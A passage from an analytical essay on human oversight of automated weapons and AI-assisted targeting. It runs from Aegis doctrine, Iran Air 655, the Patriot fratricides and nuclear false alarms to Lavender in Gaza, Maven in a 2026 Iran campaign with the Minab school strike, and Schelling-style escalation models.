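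Crews write these conditions as statements that the Navy calls doctrine. One statement might allow Auto-Special against cruise missiles, while another keeps a person in charge of shots at aircraft. A ship's officers and senior sailors start drafting the statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. Once the ship arrives, the crew disables the weapons with a hardware key and runs the doctrine to see whether anything in the area would set it off. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorised in writing, can activate the doctrine.

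This makes the captain an early example of a human before the loop. The captain is also on the loop, because the crew can turn the key back or destroy a missile in flight. Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage, had sailors demonstrate the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the officer on watch kept a hand on the key.

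Galluch told Scharre that he was happy to sail for months with no doctrine active, since a crew can handle one or two threats manually. He wanted automation for when cruise missiles arrive from several directions and a watch of ten or twelve people is already directing helicopters and fighting patrol boats. The number of decisions matters as much as the speed of each one, as it did for the overloaded reviewers of loans and emails.

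### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's recorded data.

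The radar detected the plane 47 nautical miles away and tracked it accurately throughout. The plane stayed in its assigned airway, climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. But the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The first mistake involved a separate device that read aircraft identification signals from one chosen area and did not follow a moving plane. A sailor left it set to an area near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced an F-14. The ship's main system never recorded a military code for the airliner, but from then on key members of the crew were convinced it was an F-14.

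When the plane was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing altitude. His own console would have shown it climbing, as would the console of the air-defence officer who passed the report to the captain. Neither the captain nor that officer checked, and the large screens they mainly used couldn't show altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit.

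Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of a possible threat to deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell from the desks. When an officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited until the plane was about ten miles away. At the plane's speed of roughly 380 knots, this gave his crew another minute and a half. The extra time made things worse, because nobody used it to check the plane's altitude, and Rogers received false reports that the plane was diving while he waited.

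The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same plane, and its captain judged it harmless. He considered how close it would come to his ship, how poorly suited an F-14 was to attacking ships, the lack of any fighter radar signal, and what earlier flights had done. His decision was also easier because the plane wasn't heading for him.

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the altitude error may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the plane had come from a military airfield, was still approaching and hadn't answered repeated warnings.

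Crowe's view that the crew would have treated the plane much the same without the mention of an F-14 is plausible. A sailor had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it left the coast, apparently under standing instructions. The US had also revised its rules of engagement after an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in 1987, stressing that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. So although people made the decision to fire, instructions from months earlier had already made them more likely to do so.

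Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, because a system following well-written doctrine shouldn't have fired at an airliner on a commercial route. That seems right for this plane, but it depends on the doctrine's exact rules. Iranian military aircraft also sometimes followed commercial routes and sent civilian codes, so a rule against firing on any such aircraft would have made it easy for an attacker to pose as an airliner.

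A better display might have helped without changing who made the decision. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Secretary of Defense promised to change the displays and introduce psychological testing for operators, and he disciplined nobody.

The US military was investigating itself, and Crowe's review put the main responsibility on Iran. The ship's radio warnings told the plane that it was approaching a warship in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the Vincennes in Iranian territorial waters. The technical findings are more trustworthy, partly because they embarrassed the people who published them. Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, according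 to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew because people trusted a computer that was wrong.

The engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few harmless objects to hit by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly planes. Its automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators could influence a decision. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode.

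The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that as the plane began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmers had based the criteria for such missiles on the many types available worldwide. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

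The Tornado should have identified itself with a coded radio reply, but its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code that might have identified the plane, but the missile battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

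The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, while monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. In this case, waiting would probably have saved the plane, because Patriot would have reclassified it as the plane's flight path changed.

Commanders then tried to build in a delay by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Some days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

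The standby rule was a sensible limit, but it worked only if the person lifting it knew which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

### Few enemies among many friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's heavily automated procedures suited large missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, so they may have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. If they misjudged one sighting in a million, two million sightings would still lead to two mistakes.

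Patriot's error rate looks very low or very high depending on the comparison. It shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets it engaged (18%) were friendly. The Board counted eight of the other nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the incoming missiles did any damage.

The Board also criticised the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the weak links between air-defence units, and it wanted operators to have more control. The Air Force went further after the second shootdown and barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat, though luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

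Hawley still thinks that defending against a large missile attack requires automation, because people could not keep up. He criticises the Army for treating supervision as easy. He argues that if a crew has too little training to recognise the computer's mistakes, the system is fully automatic in practice, even when the rules require human control.

Aegis and Patriot differ in who sets the objectives. An Aegis captain approves conditions for a particular deployment and can change them. Patriot's operators could choose between a few modes, but programmers had written the rules inside those modes years before. Those programmers probably had more influence over what happened to the Tornado than the 22-year-old lieutenant who decided to fire. It would be odd to call this influence power, though, because they never chose the result and presumably would have hated it. The Air Force showed more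 obvious power when it took away the batteries' permission to shoot.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

US and Soviet nuclear warning systems could raise an alarm, but people still had to decide whether to launch. A missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could have arrived much sooner. Warning officers had only a few minutes to judge whether an alarm was real if their leaders were to have time to decide.

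On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly, without relying on the computer that was processing the simulated attack, and found no missiles.

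On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, displays at US command posts showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, the command posts' displays disagreed with one another, and the sensors again showed no missiles. Both times, a few minutes' delay helped because it let officers consult a separate source.

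On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, a satellite system for detecting US missile launches. *Army of None* recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and were on alert for retaliation. Oko reported one missile, then four more.

Within minutes, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the recently introduced Soviet warning system. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. It became strong evidence as the minutes passed and no missiles appeared. The usual explanation is that the satellites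 had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov knew something about why a country would attack, which was not part of Oko's calculations. It is hard to know whether he alone prevented a war, as popular accounts often suggest, since he couldn't launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for the radars. But if he had confirmed the attack, they would have had to decide under far more pressure. His reasoning could also have failed in other circumstances, because a small first strike against Soviet command posts wasn't impossible.

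### Perimeter

In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for nuclear retaliation under conditions set in advance. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers. By their accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

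These accounts describe Perimeter as less automatic than the "doomsday machine" it is often called. Soviet leaders would have been before the loop, setting the conditions, and the duty officers would have been in the loop, since nothing would be launched unless they acted. Accounts differ on how much freedom those officers had. They might have had longer to decide than Petrov, because they would not have had to act before missiles landed, but alone in a bunker they would have had little information beyond the sensor data.

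Perimeter could also give Soviet leaders more time. Leaders who expect an attack to destroy the chain of command may feel forced to launch on the first warning. If they trust that retaliation will happen anyway, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. Nobody has tested this in war. In the pricing model, a committed rule influenced the rival because the rival knew about it. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure them but did little to deter their rivals.

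### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who set the rules | How long before use | Who could override | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Senior commanders and the ship's captain | Months | The captain | The crew misidentified a plane that the radar had tracked correctly |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's designers and the Army | Years | The battery's crew | The missile criteria were too broad and the plane's identification equipment failed |
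| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot's designers, then commanders who added the standby rule | Years for the software, days for the standby rule | Battalion headquarters and the batteries' crews | An order to get ready allowed an automatic launch at a false track |
| US alarms, 1979 and 1980 | US military commanders | Probably years | Warning officers, their commanders and the president | Simulated data and a faulty chip produced false attacks |
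| Petrov, 1983 | Soviet designers and commanders | Probably a year or more | Petrov's superiors and Soviet leaders | Satellites mistook sunlight for launches |
| Perimeter | Soviet leaders and designers | Years, with activation in a crisis | The duty officers, by not launching | No known failure, but no wartime use |

Somebody could override the system in every case, so access to separate evidence better explains why some cases ended well. NORAD's officers could look at the original sensor data, and Petrov's superiors could wait for the radars. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no contact with other units. The Vincennes's consoles showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but the people advising Rogers didn't look at it.

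### What a few accidents cannot show

These cases are well known because something went wrong, or nearly did. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, also concentrates on disasters, including Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the airliners that missiles destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. Such studies can show how control fails, but to learn how often it fails, researchers would also need to count the planes that crews correctly left alone and the missiles they correctly shot down.

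Even successful intercepts can be hard to count. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. It later cut its estimate to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, and a General Accounting Office report put the figure at 9%, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). The figures were still in dispute eight years after the war, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's two studies and a rival analysis by two MIT scientists.

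A long run without accidents is also hard to interpret. Scharre noted in 2018 that Aegis had gone nearly thirty years without another disaster like the Vincennes, and he credited crews who practise constantly and distrust the automation. He may well be right, but for most of those years the crews seldom had to fire at real attackers. In December 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived.

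There are so few cases that people can easily pick one that suits their argument. In debates about AI-assisted targeting, supporters of automation now cite the Vincennes and opponents cite the Tornado. The nuclear record is even thinner, because armed forces rarely publish cases in which an officer correctly dismissed an odd signal. Every false alarm known to outsiders ended without a launch, which is some evidence that human checks worked, but it doesn't show how likely those checks were to fail.

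## What has AI changed in military targeting?

An Aegis crew may have seconds to deal with a few incoming missiles, while the planners of an air campaign may have weeks to choose thousands of ground targets. AI has greatly increased how many ground targets armed forces can find and prepare, but there is much less evidence that it has made their choices more accurate.

### From sensor data to strike

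Armed forces call the steps that lead to an attack the kill chain. Drones, satellites, radars and listening equipment collect data. Analysts search it for possible targets, combine what different sources show about each one, and check that attacking it would be lawful. Planners match each target with an aircraft or missile, a commander approves the strike, and a crew carries it out. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another strike.

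AI mainly shortens the time it takes to find targets, combine intelligence about them and match them with aircraft that can strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this works in the US military's main targeting software. Image-recognition programs draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The software shows these targets on one map with other intelligence. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

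Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Maven project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If so, Amdahl's law implies that even instant gathering would make analysts at most 33 times faster. Faster gathering also wouldn't shorten a missile's flight, supply more bombs or correct an out-of-date record.

### Target lists in Gaza

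The first detailed accounts of how people review a machine's suggested targets came from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israel's armed forces used the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and Lavender to identify people. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that one Israeli system produced about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

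Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports their accounts. Four said Lavender at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men it had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

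Reviewers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to Abraham's article, quoted in Longreads (2024). That check could catch a woman on the list, but not a man whom Lavender had wrongly linked to Hamas.

The 20-second reviews were at least partly a decision about how much care a target deserved. One officer said that for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The number of targets does not fully explain such short reviews, since 50 of them take only 17 minutes. Pressure may also have contributed, as the officers presumably had other work and described commanders shouting for more targets.

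The military approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample and finding it 90% accurate, the officers said. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on it by mistake. The true number could be quite different, because the officers didn't explain how the military checked the sample, and accuracy depended on who counted as a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

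Commanders also set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking militant. Another said the limit was once as low as five. For the most senior Hamas officials, the limit was reportedly more than 100.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied much of this. In a published response, it called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said the military used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike.

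Parts of both accounts could be true, since the IDF was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. But the accounts contradict each other on whether software picked out suspects. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems, although it judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

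If the officers are right, the Gaza case strongly supports the claim that faster decisions shift power to whoever writes the instructions. A commander who changed the definition of an operative could add whole groups of people to the list, while the officer who approved each name thought he contributed nothing.

### How the US used Maven in Iran

The US military used AI much more heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The military's Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 project to search drone video. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data-analysis company. By 2026 the system also ran Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

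Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could ask an AI system for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that an unnamed US intelligence official credits image recognition with making targeting ten times faster and language models with making it another five times faster. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven and a related data system had cut targeting "from days into seconds", but also that coordinating targeting across Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks. The figure in seconds probably describes single steps,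 while the figure in hours seems closer to the whole process.

### Targets proposed and targets struck

Accounts of the campaign often confuse the number of targets the software proposed with the number the military struck. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Washington Post for the claim that Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But according to The Decoder's account of the Post's reporting, the system suggested "hundreds" of targets, and US forces struck roughly 1,000. Central Command also counts 1,000 targets hit, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The 1,000 figure is therefore a count of targets struck, some of which may have come from people or older lists.

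On 8 April, the White House said US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Stanley as saying "13,000 targets in 38 days" but also calls them 13,000 airstrikes. Targets and airstrikes aren't quite the same, since one target may need several strikes.

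Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from Manson's book. The pace in Iran averaged about 340 a day, so the figure is probably an estimate of what the system could handle.

The first day's total of 1,000 targets was also unusual. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). Planners had presumably prepared many of the opening targets before the war, so the first-day total is weak evidence of how quickly Maven finds new ones.

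Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the opening assault was nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. If Cooper is even roughly right, the US could already strike several hundred targets a day in 2003, so the number of targets struck can't have grown tenfold. The gain may be in speed or in targets per analyst.

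The reduction in staff is more impressive. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a well-regarded targeting cell from the 2003 war. The corps needed about 20 people, while the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction would matter, though it would also leave fewer people to notice a mistake.

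### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most careful count of the dead is in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths. Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died.

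The school stood beside an Iranian naval base, and its building had once been part of it. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary US military investigation found that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials said they didn't yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. In July, three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

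Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was human error and that new technology was unlikely to be to blame. Some later press reports, citing US officials, also blame over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

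The Pentagon hasn't published the evidence that could settle this. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). Newsweek reported that it was still unpublished on 26 November.

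AI may have contributed to the error in several ways, or not at all. Officers may have taken the school from an old list without using Maven. Maven may have ranked the outdated entry highly and so made it look trustworthy. Even if Maven worked as intended and officials are right that technology didn't cause the error, the pace it allowed may have left people too little time to check old records and catch the mistake.

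To find out, investigators would need to establish who or what put the school on the list, what the reviewers saw and how long they spent on it. Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the targeting maps and databases had the wrong location for it. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that, whether or not AI played a part, the US clearly failed to take all feasible precautions.

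### How long could reviewers spend on each target?

Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed targets in Iran, but simple division gives a sense of the time available for each target. The table is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. It assumes that each reviewer spends 12 hours a day reviewing targets and that one person reviews each target on the day of the strike.

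| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day (first day in Iran) | 340 a day (campaign average) | 5,000 a day (claimed capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 11 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours | 14 minutes |

With 20 reviewers, the number used in the Army exercises, each target would get 14 minutes of one person's time on the first day. That may be enough to look at a recent satellite image if something makes the reviewer doubt the record, but it isn't enough to investigate a site from scratch. If two people must check each target, each has half as long.

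Reviewing targets before the war would give people much more time, but the information may be out of date by the time the missile is launched. A simple safeguard would be a rule that blocks any target whose record nobody has checked for, say, a year.

### Does approval amount to control?

The Pentagon says people remain in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper wrote in March, as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Stanley wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose.

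In September 2026, witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses included researchers and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, since officers can make every final decision even if approval has become the ritual that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval was formally a human in the loop. The Pentagon could make its case much stronger by publishing how long reviewers spend on each target, how often they reject one, and how many planted errors they catch in tests.

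Outside oversight is also limited. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has published two reports in 2026 that address the problem indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers how agencies across the federal government buy AI and urges them to collect and apply lessons from past purchases. In June, GAO warned that the Pentagon's push to field weapons faster could outpace its independent testing office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

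An April 2025 GAO report found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its effort to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. CSIS describes Maven as a core part of that effort. Kane and Chaudhry write that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased its approved suppliers of advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

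The Pentagon also plans to put its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command requires legislation, though the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers, purchasing and legal authority, but not who will decide what the drones may attack.

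### Output, accuracy and military results

There is good evidence that AI raises output. The reported staff savings come from exercises, and many of the claims about speed come from officials with an interest in Maven, but the US did strike targets at a very high rate for 38 days.

There is almost no evidence on how accurate AI targeting is. Stanley's written testimony gives no error rate, and the 90% figure for Lavender comes from the military that used it. The White House called all 13,000 targets in Iran legitimate, but journalists reported visible destruction of civilian sites. Even if AI improves accuracy, it might not reduce the number of mistakes. If it halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, mistaken strikes rise by half.

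US officials say that Maven's speed let the US disable Iranian forces and stop them from rebuilding, which is plausible. But the US also had far more aircraft and missiles than Iran, and might have destroyed many of the same targets without Maven, though more slowly. Iran could still hit back. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He also called it "a losing equation" to shoot down a $20,000 drone with a missile that costs millions.

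By September, Stanley was saying the war had shown a need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). If the main limit is the supply of weapons, finding targets even faster helps little.

It is also harder to say who set the objectives in Iran than in Gaza. The White House published broad categories of targets, and commanders could choose the criteria for Maven's lists. But the public doesn't know who set the confidence level at which the software marks something as a target, or who decided how it ranks targets. Commanders may have chosen these settings for this campaign, or Palantir's engineers may have built them in years earlier, as Patriot's programmers did.

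## Can fast automated responses escalate a crisis that neither side wants?

In Iran, the US used AI to fight a war it had chosen. If two sides' automated systems react to each other, they could also start or widen a war that neither side has chosen. The theory behind this worry dates from the 1950s.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to, or because he thinks the man expects him to shoot, and the man can reason the same way.

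This could apply to two nuclear powers. In an example with invented numbers, each side loses nothing if there is peace and 100 if it is struck first. A side that strikes first loses 40, because the victim hits back with whatever survives, and if both strike at once, each loses 70. A side that thinks the other will strike with probability *p* expects to lose 100*p* if it waits and 40(1 − *p*) + 70*p* if it strikes. It therefore expects to lose less by striking once *p* exceeds about 57%. Both sides may then attack, though both would much prefer peace.

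Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. If each side starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of attack, and keeps revising its estimate to 10% plus half of the other side's current estimate, both estimates rise to 20%. If each adds 80% of the other's estimate instead of half, both rise to 50%.

Schelling asked whether rational players would reason like this. In his simplest model, fear either leaves both sides at peace or tips both into attacking, without building up gradually. It does build up once he allows for warning systems that make mistakes. If one side starts reacting to weaker signs of attack, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to react to weaker signs too.

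Shorter warning times make this worse. An attack that arrives sooner can destroy more weapons before the victim uses them, so the side that strikes first loses less. If its loss is 20 instead of 40, and the loss from a simultaneous strike is 60, the estimated chance of being attacked at which a side would strike first falls from 57% to 33%. Two sides whose mutual suspicion had raised their estimates to 50% would now attack. Less warning also leaves less time to find out whether an alarm is real. NORAD's officers needed about six minutes to dismiss the 1979 false alarm, which would have been too long if the missiles had seemed to be five minutes away.

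AI could lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons without making any weapon faster. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes the concerns of experts convened by RAND, a US research organisation. They thought better analysis of sensor data could convince countries, rightly or wrongly, that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. They also worried that commanders might launch a strike on the advice of an AI assistant that had received wrong information.

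The usual remedy is to make weapons hard to destroy, for example by putting them in submarines. The magazine introduction to Schelling's 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that can survive an attack and so "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". If striking first leads to a loss of 80 because so much of the other side's force survives, and a simultaneous strike leads to a loss of 90, the threshold rises to 89%.

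This reasoning sometimes contradicts ordinary ideas about disarmament, as Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each enemy missile has a 50% chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy can cut them to 100 by firing 200. Cutting 400 to 100 takes two shots at each missile, or 800 in all, and cutting 800 to 100 takes three at each, or 2,400. An agreed limit of 200 missiles per side would therefore make a first strike feasible, while a limit of 400 would not.

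### Flash wars and fast defences

In *Army of None*, Scharre uses "flash war" for a military version of the stock market's Flash Crash, in which two sides' autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate before people can step in. Neither side's programmers can test for this properly, because they don't have the other side's software. Nobody can halt both sides' weapons at once, as an exchange can halt all trading, so each side would have to stop its own systems and risk that the other side's would keep firing.

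Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that speed can make a crisis less stable before anyone fires a weapon. A state that fears losing a war at machine speed has a reason to strike early or to hand more decisions to machines. Rivals may also overestimate each other, because a weapon's degree of autonomy depends mostly on software they can't see. But Horowitz doesn't think states will automate everything they can, because commanders want reliable weapons that won't start an unwanted fight.

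There is also a good argument that speed can calm a crisis. A ship that can shoot down missiles in seconds doesn't have to sink every vessel that might launch one, so its captain can wait. Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter could likewise have waited to see whether a warning was real. If both sides have defences like this, neither gains much from a surprise attack.

However, the argument depends on what the defence protects. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival can intercept 20. The rival's defence is of little use against all 100, but if the rival strikes first and destroys 80, it can stop the remaining 20. This makes striking first more attractive. Fast defences are most clearly stabilising when they protect a country's ability to retaliate, and less so when they could protect an attacker from retaliation. The defence must also be reliable. Patriot stopped missiles in 2003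 but also shot down friendly aircraft, and a similar mistake against a hostile country's aircraft in a crisis could have started a war.

### Why speed matters even if it doesn't make anyone more aggressive

Suppose each side answers every attack with 1.2 times the force it has just received. The table shows how the force grows from one attack to the next, and how it shrinks if each side answers with 0.8 times the force instead.

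| Number of responses | Each is 1.2 times the last | Each is 0.8 times the last |
|---|---|---|
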